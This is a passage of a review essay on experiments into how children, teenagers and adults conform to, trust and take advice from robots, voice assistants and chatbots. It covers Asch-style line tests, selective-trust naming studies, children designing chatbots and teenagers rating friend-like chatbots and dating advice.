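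Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the line test itself kept people from conforming to robots. They thought people taking the test weigh their confidence in their own answer against their trust in the others. Asch's students had good reason to think that their fellow students could see as well as they could. Someone facing robots is just as sure of the lines but trusts the robots less, and so has little reason to change their answer. The researchers therefore chose a game with no obvious answer.

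Thirty adults played the game, each with three robots. In every round the player saw a word, such as "irony", and picked which of six whimsical pictures fitted it best. Half of the players then saw an anonymous count of the votes for each picture, and the other half did not. Everyone could then change their choice before learning the correct answer. In 6 of the 20 rounds, the robots all voted for the same reasonable picture that the player had not chosen.

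Players who saw the votes switched to the robots' picture in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for players who did not see them. Two-thirds of those who saw the votes switched at least once. But in the round where the word was "control", every player chose a picture of a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched. People seem to have used the robots' votes only when they were unsure.

They were also less likely to follow the robots once the robots had proved unreliable. Players who had switched and been right switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had switched and been wrong. More than half of the players who had been wrong never followed the robots again. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of the players who saw the votes said that the robots, or the group as a whole, probably knew better. None mentioned peer pressure.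 Yet players who saw the votes reported feeling more pressure from the robots than players who did not, and those who felt the most pressure tended to switch most. Salomons and colleagues conclude that the conformity was mainly informational. That seems right, although people are bad at identifying why they conform.

The robots in the picture game were modified versions of MyKeepon, a snowman-shaped toy 15 centimetres tall and designed for young children. If adults defer to these robots when unsure of an answer, a small, childlike body does not on its own make a robot easy to ignore, which weakens one explanation for the Plymouth result.

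It also suggests another reason why the Plymouth children yielded. Vollmer and colleagues meant the line test to measure normative conformity, but the answers were less obvious to children than to adults. Children got about one in eight wrong when tested alone, while adults made almost no mistakes. A child who has trouble with some of the lines has a sensible reason to listen to three robots that sound certain. Part of the difference between the age groups may therefore come from how hard the task was for each, in which case it would shrink if adults were given lines they found equally hard. Letting the children answer privately on some trials, as Haun and Tomasello did with their lamp, would have helped to separate the wish to fit in from trust in the robots' answers.

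Brandstetter's null result suggests that making the lines harder to compare may not be enough to sway adults, but adding more robots may help. *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant’s Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019) tested 54 adults in Japan, who compared lines that differed by only one to three millimetres after hearing two, four or six 28-centimetre-tall robots agree on a wrong answer. Participants conformed more to six robots than to two or four, with no significant difference between two and four. Asch found that having more than three human confederates added little. Robots may need greater numbers to have the same effect, perhaps because each one has less influence. Nobody in this experiment judged the lines alone, and with lines this close in length, some of the apparent conformity must be ordinary error. The comparison between group sizes is still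 valid because all three groups had the same lines.

Two later papers conclude that robots can exert normative pressure on adults too. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that the Plymouth study had put one person among a group of robots, when in ordinary life robots are more likely to be the minority. They used Asch's test with robots in the minority and concluded that a social robot can induce normative conformity. This arrangement is more realistic, but it includes other people, so the result does not contradict the finding that adults ignore a group made up only of robots. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, had 63 adults play a subjective game with three robots and concluded that the robots caused both informational and normative conformity.

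*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews this literature and finds that machines reliably exert informational influence, especially when a task is difficult or rushed, but often exert no normative influence unless they have strong human-like features such as a face or a gaze. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) attributes the conflicting results to differences in age and task. It cites only the Plymouth study for the effect of age, so that part of its explanation depends heavily on those 22 children.

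Adults resist small robots that are plainly wrong about something the adults can see. They are much less resistant when they don't know the answer, which is the case for most questions people ask a machine.

### Teenagers, avatars and groups of chatbots

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Plymouth experiment with children. The closest extensions involve adolescents and have little in common with it except that a machine tries to sway a young person.

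González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, had 22 secondary school students work through a three-part geometry problem with Furhat, a robot with a human-like face. All three parts were of a kind the students knew from class. On the last part, the robot proposed a wrong solution and defended it. Every student had already produced evidence for the right solution while working on the problem, but 14 of the 22 ended up agreeing with the robot, three at once and eleven after a debate.

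The 64% rate is much higher than any at Plymouth, but the two can't be compared directly. The Plymouth robots named a line and said nothing more, while this one gave reasons in a neutral tone, without any sign of doubt. Each student also made one decision rather than twelve. The study had no comparison group in which a person argued for the same wrong solution, or in which students reconsidered their work without being contradicted. The result does count against the idea that young people become immune to robots' influence once they leave primary school, since these students had relevant knowledge and a single robot still talked most of them out of it.

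González-Oliveras and colleagues looked for patterns among the students who resisted. Students who thought themselves good at maths may resist more, and those who often use chatbots may resist less. The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers offer these patterns as hypotheses for larger studies. They also suggest that a robot should signal uncertainty when its information is less reliable.

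*Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) tested encouragement to take risks, which is closer to what parents fear from peer pressure. The 113 participants, adolescents averaging about 17 years old, played a computer game in which each key press inflates a balloon. A bigger balloon earns more points but may burst at any moment. They played both alone and with an animated on-screen character that looked either human or robotic. The character urged half of them to be bold, with phrases such as "don't stop", and the other half to be cautious.

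Participants took fewer risks with the cautious character, pressing the key an average of 1,042 times, compared with 1,158 times alone. The bold character made no difference, with 1,202 presses with it and 1,204 without. Whether the character looked like a person or a robot did not matter either. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that such characters could be used in campaigns against smoking or bullying. In this game, though, the warnings did not clearly help. Participants who heard them burst slightly fewer balloons, but their average score fell by a quarter, from 404 to 303, so they had become more careful without getting better at judging the risk.

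Machines may be able to encourage teenagers to take risks as well as calm them, even though the bold character had little effect here. The researchers suspect that participants playing alone were already exploring how far they could inflate the balloon, which would have left the character little room to increase their risk-taking. They cite an earlier experiment by Hanoch and colleagues in which a physical robot's encouragement increased risk-taking among undergraduates. Participants in both studies risked losing only points or a little money.

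A majority of chatbots is cheaper to create than a majority of robots, since one program can produce any number of chatbots. Early research on this has mostly involved adults. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes studies in which a group of chatbot personas that shared participants' social identity made participants more willing to donate or shifted their bias on social issues. In one of these studies, people treated the chatbots as a search tool and did not take their agreement as a sign of reliability. But its questions concerned social issues with no correct answer, so the result may not extend to matters of fact.

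Ignoring agreement among several chatbots would often be the right response. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) notes that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge. Five chatbots running on one model may not be five separate sources. Adults who know how the system is built can work this out. Preschoolers probably could not, but no experiment appears to have tested children with several chatbots.

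## Experiments on whom children believe: people, robots or chatbots

The Plymouth children could check the robots' answers against the lines on the screen, but a four-year-old who asks a machine what aardvarks eat can only decide whether the machine is worth believing. For about twenty years, developmental psychologists have studied that kind of decision with much the same procedure, using people as the speakers at first and, more recently, robots and voice assistants.

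*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the two-stage procedure. First, the child watches two informants name objects she already knows, such as a ball, a cup and a book. One informant names them all correctly, and the other gets them all wrong, for example by calling the ball a shoe. The experimenter then shows her an unfamiliar object, perhaps an odd piece of plumbing, and asks which informant she would like to ask about it. Whichever she picks, both informants answer. One calls the object a "lorp" and the other a "blap", and the experimenter asks the child what she thinks it is.

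Both words are made up, so the child's only evidence is what happened with the ball, the cup and the book. If she ignored that evidence, she would side with the accurate informant about half the time. Trust counts as selective when children as a group side with the accurate informant clearly more than half the time.

A child asked to choose between two informants has to pick one, even if she believes neither. Some researchers therefore give each child a single informant, who is either always right or always wrong about familiar objects, and count how often she accepts that informant's names for new ones. This measures how much she trusts the informant rather than which of two she prefers. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results when one of the informants is a machine.

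### How preschoolers judge people

In an early experiment by the psychologists Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris, four-year-olds preferred the informant who had been right, and three-year-olds did not. *Shall I Trust You?* cites the result and reports that Koenig and Harris linked this age difference to children's growing understanding of what other people know and believe. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review of 45 studies published between 2008 and 2018, concludes that preschoolers are not naive about what they hear, although people in many cultures assume that children believe everything.

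Psychologists disagree about how much children reason when making these choices, and Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe evidence on both sides. Young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice, which suggests they follow a rule of thumb. But when three-year-olds have met one person who is good at naming toys and another who is good at fixing them, they ask the first what a new toy is called and take a broken toy to the second.

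Children also prefer to learn from informative speakers. In an experiment from *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, one character made only statements that had to be true and conveyed no information, while another made informative statements that the children could not check. Children preferred to learn from the second character on some measures by age four and on all of them by five. This preference usually works well with people, because someone with plenty to say about a subject tends to know it. It is less reliable with chatbots, which can give a detailed answer about almost anything, whether or not the answer is correct.

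In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested whether Chinese children would leave with a stranger who had given them accurate or inaccurate information. The stranger's accuracy affected whether five- and six-year-olds left, but not whether three- and four-year-olds did.

### Robots and faceless machines

Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman, of the University of Michigan, ran the procedure with robots in place of people. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes their two experiments. In one, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a woman sitting between a purple Nao and an orange one, the small humanoid robots that Vollmer and colleagues used. She asked both robots to name familiar things such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and one got every name wrong. The robots then gave different names to blobby plastic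 objects, such as "gobi" and "danu", and the children preferred to learn from the robot that had named the familiar things correctly.

Brink and Wellman also asked the three-year-olds how far they thought the robots could think and choose for themselves, a quality psychologists call psychological agency. Children who attributed more agency to the robots were more likely to favour the accurate robot over the one that made mistakes. This counts against the common worry that children who anthropomorphise a machine will believe whatever it says.

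A further 47 three-year-olds saw two blobs that looked like plastic sea urchins. A hand pulled a string to start each one talking, in the same voice as the robots. These children could tell which blob had been right, but they did not consistently believe it afterwards. Brink and Wellman conclude that young children have to see some agency in a machine before its past accuracy has much influence on whether they believe it. Their comparison cannot isolate agency, however, because the blobs also had no face, never interacted with the woman and needed someone to pull a string.

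Slightly older children do keep track of a voice assistant's mistakes, even though it has no face either. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, paired each of 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were just over four on average, with one voice assistant, robot or person that was either accurate or inaccurate. The children believed the accurate voice assistant and distrusted the inaccurate one, and they did the same with the robot. This result may differ from Brink and Wellman's because the children were a year older, or because a voice assistant answers when someone speaks to it, which may be enough to make it seem like a source of information.

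Age probably affects whom children believe. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, tested preschoolers with informants that did not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent person. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots that showed hardly any agency. By that age, it seems, children can trust an accurate machine even if it does not appear alive.

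### When a person and a machine disagree

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five, each with either a robot or an adult as informant. Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the informant had been wrong, older children distrusted robots and people about equally, while younger children distrusted robots more. According to the blog post *Do Children Learn Effectively From Robots?*, the study split younger from older children at the median age of 4.58 years.

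So the younger children were more gullible towards people than towards machines. The preschoolers Geng and colleagues tested showed much the same pattern, generally trusting even people who had named familiar objects wrongly. In both experiments, which were run in different countries, children of around four were less willing to trust a robot that had made mistakes than a person who had.

Neither result shows why. One possibility is that the adults in a child's life have been right about names thousands of times, so a few odd answers from one more adult barely reduce her trust in adults generally, whereas she has no such history with robots. Another is that the child thinks the adult is joking. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found that children picked an unreliable person, but not an unreliable robot, as having done things on purpose. A child who thinks a woman called a ball a shoe for fun may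 still expect a serious answer about something new.

Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues paired a competent robot with an incompetent human, giving children a reason to choose each. According to Huang's summary in *Preschoolers and competent robot* (2023), five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot and three-year-olds had no preference, whether the robot looked like a person or like a truck. Three-year-olds would have chosen the robot if they cared only about accuracy, or the human if they cared only about learning from a person. Their even split fits the idea that both mattered to them, but children who lost track of who had been right would also split evenly.

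Stower and colleagues showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming familiar objects. Sometimes both named the objects correctly, sometimes only the robot did and sometimes only the person did. The children generally believed the reliable one if the other had been unreliable, and leaned towards the robot if both had been reliable. PsyPost reported the second finding under the headline *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, which omits the condition that both had been reliable. Choosing the robot is not a mistake when both have the same record, and a child may do it only because robots are more interesting.

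The age trend in this experiment is harder to fit with the others. PsyPost reports that younger children leaned most towards the robot, while older children increasingly preferred the person, particularly when the person was reliable. In Singapore and China, it was the youngest children who made allowances for people's mistakes. The difference could be due to the design, because children in this experiment chose between a robot and a person, whereas those in Singapore and China accepted or rejected what a single informant told them. A three-year-old could find a robot more appealing than a woman when both are on a screen, and still be quicker to stop believing the robot if it makes mistakes.

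None of these experiments found that children preferred a machine that had been wrong to a person who had been right. A general tendency to believe machines over people would have produced that preference.

### A partner that starts making mistakes

A machine that a child uses at home may be right for a week and then wrong. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, built this kind of change in accuracy into a game that 168 American children aged four to seven played over Zoom. Each child's partner, on pre-recorded video, was either a young woman called Anne or a Nao robot. In each of eight rounds, the child saw an unfamiliar object with three possible names, heard the partner suggest one, and then chose a name. A bell or a buzzer immediately gave the result.

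The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, depending on the child's group, the partner said "oops I made a mistake", said this and apologized, or pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

In the first round, before the children knew whether their partner was reliable, 62% followed the robot and 61% followed Anne, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The children therefore trusted an unknown robot about as much as an unknown adult. Their trust grew after the partner had been right twice. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of the children in each group still followed the partner. After two mistakes, between 25% and 43% did, except in the group whose partner was Anne and had boasted of misleading them, where only 7% did.

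It is reasonable to follow a partner that has been right four times and wrong once. Abandoning it after a second mistake is arguably hasty, because four correct answers out of six is still better than a one-in-three guess. But the children may have noticed that both mistakes were recent and concluded, correctly, that something had changed. Either way, they stopped believing the robot after it made repeated errors.

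Older children were more suspicious throughout. Each extra year of age lowered the odds of following the partner by about a quarter while the partner was still doing well, so older children missed some correct answers. They were also less forgiving of a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that six- and seven-year-olds, whose schools have begun to assess their reading and writing, took a word game more seriously as a test of learning.

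In the same game, 168 adults (average age 34) were more trusting than the older children, so this suspicion does not simply keep growing with age. Both children and adults lost trust fastest in partners that misled them deliberately, but only the children, especially the older ones, rejected such a partner's help outright. The adults were recruited through an online research platform and may have cared less about the game, which could explain part of the difference.

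An apology helped the robot more than it helped Anne. Older children's odds of following an apologetic robot were 3.3 times their odds of following an apologetic woman, but the margin of error runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the true difference could be slight. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it in this form. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children hear a person's apology as good manners, but do not expect manners from a machine and so take its apology as sincere. If they are right, the effect is a weakness in children's judgment, because a program can easily produce an apology without improving afterward.

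Flanagan and colleagues also looked for Brink and Wellman's link between agency and trust but did not find it. Children who thought the robot had a mind of its own did not trust it more overall than other children did, but those who believed it knew the answers to a lot of questions did. These children were four to seven years old, while Brink and Wellman's were three, which again suggests that whether a robot seems alive matters less to older children than whether it seems knowledgeable.

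### Questions a machine can answer

A voice assistant that answers reliably about the planets may have no information about a child's grandmother. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) compared how children treated statements from an unfamiliar voice assistant and from a person. An earlier conference summary, *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard and Danovitch, 2021), reports that seven- and eight-year-olds trusted a voice assistant for information about science and culture, while four- and five-year-olds trusted it to provide personal information about the researcher and also thought it more like a human.

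The older children's trust matched the information a voice assistant is likely to have. The younger children trusted it about a stranger's private affairs, though a device just out of its box has no access to such information. They seem to have mistakenly treated it as an acquaintance of the researcher rather than as something closer to an encyclopedia.

Children do not automatically prefer a device's answer, even on factual questions. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* describes research in which Chinese children aged five to eight heard conflicting answers to questions such as how many days Mars takes to orbit the sun. The voice assistant's answer was 600 and their teacher's was 700. The children overwhelmingly believed the teacher, including when the teacher was wrong. They showed loyalty to a familiar person more than skill at detecting errors,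 so their trust would protect them from a machine's mistakes only when the teacher was better informed.

Basu reports that children ask voice assistants many questions about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. Manufacturers often program the devices to answer "I don't know" to questions about Santa or the tooth fairy, which may make them seem less trustworthy to a child. Chatbots built on language models rarely fail to answer in this way, so some of the scepticism researchers recorded towards older voice assistants may not apply to them.

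Children can doubt a device and still think it is very clever. Andries and Robertson (2023) surveyed and interviewed Scottish children aged 6 to 11, who overestimated how intelligent voice assistants were. *Honest machines?*, a review of research on trustworthy technology for children, distinguishes social over-trust, which is treating a machine too much like a person, from epistemic over-trust, which is believing too much of what it says. Preschoolers show social over-trust, for example, when they copy obviously pointless actions by a Nao robot, much as they copy people. According to the review, younger children respond more to human-like features, while older children are more inclined to trust machines for information.

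Older children's greater trust in machines for facts need not conflict with their greater suspicion of the robot in the game. Both can come from paying attention to what an informant is likely to know. A ten-year-old who asks a search engine for the height of a mountain has used it many times and has a fair idea of what it is good at. The older children in the game knew only what they could see of their partner, and nothing about a Nao suggests that it is an authority on made-up words.

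Children may not become selective about which robots they believe until they are about seven. *The Minds That Matter* describes an experiment in which children chose between humanoid robots with capacities that the experimenter called "mind", "heart" or "body", roughly thinking, emotion and bodily sensation. Half of the 96 participants decided which robot to believe about new facts, and the other half decided which to follow on social matters, such as how many cookies to give. Children became selective about facts at about seven and a half, but did not become selective on social matters.

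Young adults make a similar distinction between people and AI. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian university students 30 short scenarios and asked whether they would rather consult a chatbot such as ChatGPT or a person. The students favoured the chatbot on factual matters and the person on interpersonal ones. The researchers fitted a drift diffusion model, the type that Bownds describes for children's perceptual judgments, and found that students began with almost no leaning towards either side and formed their preference as they considered each scenario. The choices were hypothetical and the students never learned whether the chatbot would have been right, so the result shows what they expected of AI, not how well they could judge it.

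### Liking a machine and believing it

In *Young children treat robots as informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues found that how much children believe a robot can differ from how much they like it. This is relevant to toys and companions, which designers put great effort into making likeable. The researchers introduced 17 children aged three to five to two furry robots, one yellow and one green, at a preschool near Boston. An operator elsewhere controlled each robot's speech and movements. One robot looked at whoever was talking and glanced at the objects under discussion. The other made a similar number of movements at random moments and looked at the child only while it was speaking itself, so to an adult it seemed not to be listening.

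Neither robot had a record of being right or wrong. After each described its favourite animal, the experimenter showed the child an unfamiliar animal and suggested asking one of the robots what it was. Fourteen of the 17 children chose to ask the attentive robot. When the robots gave different names for the animal, 11 children accepted the attentive robot's name and 3 accepted the other's, a difference just short of statistical significance.

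Although the children treated the attentive robot as the better source of information, they liked the two robots equally. They gave each an average of 2.4 stickers, and nearly all of them wanted to come back and play with both. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest difference in liking, but the results for liking were very different from the results for the robots as sources of information.

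A language-model toy is attentive in one way, because every reply responds to what the child has just said, but attentiveness is weak evidence of accuracy. If the result holds more widely, such a toy would have an advantage as an informant before it had shown that it was accurate. Seeing it make obvious mistakes might remove that advantage, but Breazeal and colleagues did not test this.

Stower and colleagues also found that children still tended to prefer the robot socially when it had been unreliable, so a child may still want a robot's company after she stops believing what it says. For example, a child who has learned that her toy is often wrong about animals may keep talking to it every day.

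*Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* reports an experiment in which children rated a robot with a cautious style as more likeable than one with an eager style, but not as significantly more competent or trustworthy. Average likeability ratings were 4.93 and 4.66, apparently out of five. When children rate everything close to the maximum, there is little room for differences to appear, so the lack of a significant difference in trust is weak evidence that a robot's style doesn't affect trust.

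*Does your robot know?* (2021) suggests that children may answer such questions to please the adult asking them, and that behaviour is a better guide than a questionnaire to whether a child trusts a robot. It adds that a child may trust a robot but not its information, or the reverse. Avery, the child who kept correcting the Cayla doll and then rated it as always truthful, is an example.

### Chatbots that children build

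Children in the robot experiments could recognize mistakes because they could tell a ball from a shoe or because a buzzer sounded. A chatbot built on a generative language model gives no such signal when it is wrong. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, and children often ask it questions because they don't know the subject. Even children who can track an informant's accuracy may therefore be unable to tell how accurate a chatbot has been.

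She is then likely to rely on other cues, such as how confident the speaker seems. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025) argues that high-school students' trust in information from a talking robot depends on how correct and how confident the robot seems to them. If they cannot judge whether it is correct, they can rely only on how confident it seems.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had children design chatbots themselves. The 115 participants, from second-graders to 18-year-olds, made 119 chatbots in three workshops. They wrote a purpose, a personality and a set of rules for each one, and used sliders to set how it would talk. The confidence slider made the chatbot state answers flatly at its highest setting and begin with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" at its lowest. The transparency slider controlled how openly the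 chatbot explained its limits and reasoning.

The platform also planted errors, because Ozturk and colleagues wanted every student to encounter convincing mistakes. If a student's instructions were vague or incoherent, a hidden process kept rewriting the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong until the student improved the design.

| Age group | Average confidence setting (1–3) | Average transparency setting (1–3) | How well replies matched the design (1–4) |
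|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary, 7–9 | 2.68 | 2.18 | not scored |
| Middle school, 10–13 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.75 |
| High school, 14–18 | 2.29 | 2.59 | 3.10 |

The two younger groups made their chatbots sound more certain and less open about their limits than the high-school students did. By the end of the workshop, the middle-school students reported knowing much more about how chatbots make things up, but many still chose high confidence for their chatbots.

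Some children used "trustworthy" to mean something other than truthful. Of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle-school students made, 10 were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student who had made a truthful science chatbot and a deliberately false one called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. That is a valid use of the word, but it would not help a child decide whether to believe an answer. The youngest children used the word differently again. A teacher recalled a pupil who could not trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story, because the character had eaten everyone's picnic.

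Ozturk and colleagues then compared the students' trust in their chatbots with how well the chatbots worked. A language model scored 1,568 exchanges with 61 of the chatbots on whether the replies answered the user and fitted the personality, rules and purpose the student had written. Only 45% of the replies adequately served the stated purpose. Middle-school students trusted their chatbots more than these scores justified, whereas high-school students' trust was more conditional and their chatbots scored better.

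The score measures how closely a chatbot followed its design, not whether its answers were true, so a chatbot that a student told to lie could score well by lying. The finding is therefore that the younger students overrated how well their chatbots worked, which people of any age may do with something they have just made. The gap was concentrated in the middle-school hobby chatbots, which averaged 2.56, while chatbots for schoolwork scored about equally well in both age groups. The planted errors may have widened the gap, because they were most common in chatbots with the vaguest designs.

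Ozturk and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute the difference to age. The middle-school students attended a two-day summer camp and gave interviews in groups of two or three. The high-school group had only 15 students, who took part online over six weeks and spoke to a researcher alone. A twelve-year-old among friends at a camp might well praise a joke chatbot more than she would in private.

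They propose a future study in which children try a kind chatbot that gives wrong answers and a cold one that gives right answers. This would be close to the procedure with the ball and the shoe, except that the kind chatbot would be the inaccurate one and the child would need some way of finding out which chatbot was wrong.

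## Experiments on requests, secrets and advice

Children can do what a machine asks without believing anything it tells them. In a laboratory at the University of Washington, a humanoid robot called Robovie asked 90 children to shake hands, move a ball out of its way and, after a game, accept a hug. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) report in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that 97% shook hands, all moved the ball and 94% hugged the robot.

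Children lost nothing by doing these favours and would probably have done most of them for any polite stranger. The talking doll Cayla made a bigger request, urging children to look inside a forbidden box, but failed to persuade them. Other experiments have tested whether machines can get children to give away secrets or stickers, and whether teenagers trust a chatbot's advice about friends and dating.

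### Telling a robot a secret

In 2011, Cindy Bethel, Matthew Stevenson and Brian Scassellati tested whether children aged about four to six would share a secret with a robot. The investigator told each child a secret and asked them to keep it. Later, during a break in a game of follow-the-leader, either a humanoid robot or an adult asked the child up to five questions meant to draw out the secret. According to Williams and colleagues, the children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult, and needed about as much prompting.

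The experiment found no difference, but the statistical results were too inconclusive to rule one out. The secret also belonged to the investigator rather than the child. A four-year-old who gives it away may be bad at keeping secrets from anyone who asks, so her doing so is weak evidence that she would confide a worry of her own.

Williams and colleagues modelled Cayla's repeated prompts on this experiment. The prompts may have failed because children had to decide to disobey to open the box, whereas they can let a secret slip carelessly.

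*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) draws on 142 interviews in which social robots asked children aged 8 to 17 about their own experiences of bullying. A child who tells a robot about a bully may not realise that adults will hear the recording, so her willingness to talk is a privacy problem as well as a possible benefit.

### What children think they owe a robot

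Each child's session with the robot Robovie ended in a staged quarrel, in which a second experimenter interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair and that it was scared of the dark, but the experimenter put it in the closet anyway. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so every child saw nearly the same scene. Kahn and colleagues then interviewed the children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, for about 50 minutes.

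| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie could be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| they could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| they might go to Robovie for comfort if sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Across all ages, 54% objected to putting Robovie in the closet. If it had been a person, 98% would have objected, and if it had been a broom, none would have. On a scale made up of 14 moral questions, the 9- and 12-year-olds averaged 8.3 and 8.9, while the 15-year-olds averaged 5.6. The two younger groups did not differ significantly, so the drop came between 12 and 15.

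When the interviewer mentioned another child's theory that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% of the children rejected it, with no difference between the ages, so the teenagers had not simply seen through the trick. The 15-year-olds also disagreed with one another more than the younger children did, and some thought they owed the robot a good deal despite their group's lower average.

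Children's willingness to confide in Robovie fell much less with age than their belief that it had feelings. The comparison is rough because each group had 30 children, so three children answering differently would change a figure by ten percentage points. But it suggests that teenagers may be willing to tell a machine their secrets even if they doubt that it feels anything.

The robot's appearance may matter too. *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* describes an experiment by Sommer and colleagues in which children aged 4 to 10 judged how acceptable it was to "harm" various things by placing a box over them. Older children found it more acceptable than younger children did to harm objects and animal-like robots, but concern for humanoid robots was similar across ages.

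Moral regard for a robot could make children less willing to contradict or refuse it. Robovie complimented each child on "orange" shoes that were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. When the interviewer asked why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward, and one said that he did not want to "embarrass him". But regard led few children to defend the robot. More than half later said that shutting it in the closet was wrong, but the researchers recorded a spoken response to that scene from no more than 4%. The children may not have felt free to argue with the adult in charge.

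### Sharing, curiosity and products

A robot can also influence children by example. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), 61 children aged 8 to 10 took turns with a robot to play four rounds of a game against a computer. After each round, the child and the robot could each give away stickers. The robot gave generously with some children and gave little with others. Children with the generous robot gave away more stickers.

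The generous robot also raised children's estimates of how many other children share. This is odd, because a robot's generosity is poor evidence about children. The children may have treated the robot as one of them, or inferred from its behaviour what the adults running the game expected.

In the first round only, the generous robot made children more likely to give something, while its effect on how much they gave was clearest in the last round. Its influence had not worn off by the end, though the experiment lasted only four rounds. There was no group without a robot, so it is unclear whether the generous robot made children more generous or the other robot made them less generous.

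Children may pick up curiosity and persistence from robots in the same way. Williams and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence that robots can change children's behaviour. Gordon and colleagues tested whether children become more curious around a curious robot, and Park and colleagues tested whether a robot can teach a "growth mindset", the belief that ability improves with effort. If robots can change behaviour like this, the influence that worries parents could also be useful in a classroom.

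Advertisers have an interest in this kind of influence, but nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a robot or voice assistant changes which products children choose. DiPaola, Ostrowski and colleagues (2022), in *Children's Perspectives of Advertising with Social Robots*, studied children's views of advertising by robots, on the grounds that children are starting to build rapport with robots at home. Gizmodo has asked whether people would follow a robot's recommendations more than ordinary advertising. A simple test would be to have a toy recommend one of two snacks to some children, show others an advertisement for the same snack, and compare what each group picks.

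### Friend-like chatbots and teenagers

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reports the best experiment on how a chatbot talks to young adolescents. The researchers recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and had everyone read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages her to talk to them about it.

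The friend-like chatbot said "I care" and "I've got your back", while the openly machine-like one mentioned that AI has no feelings and talked about what many students experience.

Among adolescents, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the machine-like one and 19% liked both equally, excluding 27 who did not want to talk to either and 4 who were unsure. With those 31 included, about 60% preferred the friend-like chatbot. Parents were more cautious, but 53% of them also preferred the friend-like version for their child, compared with 29% for the machine-like one.

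| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Friend-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The effect on closeness was by far the strongest. The effect on trust is less certain, since Kim and colleagues do not list it among the results that held up when they controlled for earlier AI use and diagnoses. They conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. However, the gap in average helpfulness was wider than the gap in trust, so the friend-like version may well have seemed more helpful too.

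Younger adolescents trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more than older ones did. Most participants preferred it. They reported more anxiety than those who preferred the machine-like one, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Kim and colleagues describe them as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but their average anxiety score was 51, on a scale where the average young person scores 50. The 35 or so who preferred the machine-like chatbot averaged 45, so most of the difference in anxiety comes from their unusually low scores.

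The experiment shows what young adolescents like to read. None of them talked to either chatbot or had a problem of their own to solve, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would act on the advice. The two versions also differed in several ways, including warmth, praise and promises of support, so it's unclear which of these the adolescents liked.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring whether teenagers would follow advice. *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice* had 404 adolescents aged 13 to 17 read three realistic dating conflicts, each with advice from a parent or a language model. They rated how much the advice would help them cope, how trustworthy it was and how likely they would be to use it. The language models' advice scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the parents', a real but modest advantage. If the ratings follow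 a bell curve, a random piece of advice from a language model would be rated higher than a random piece from a parent about 58% of the time.

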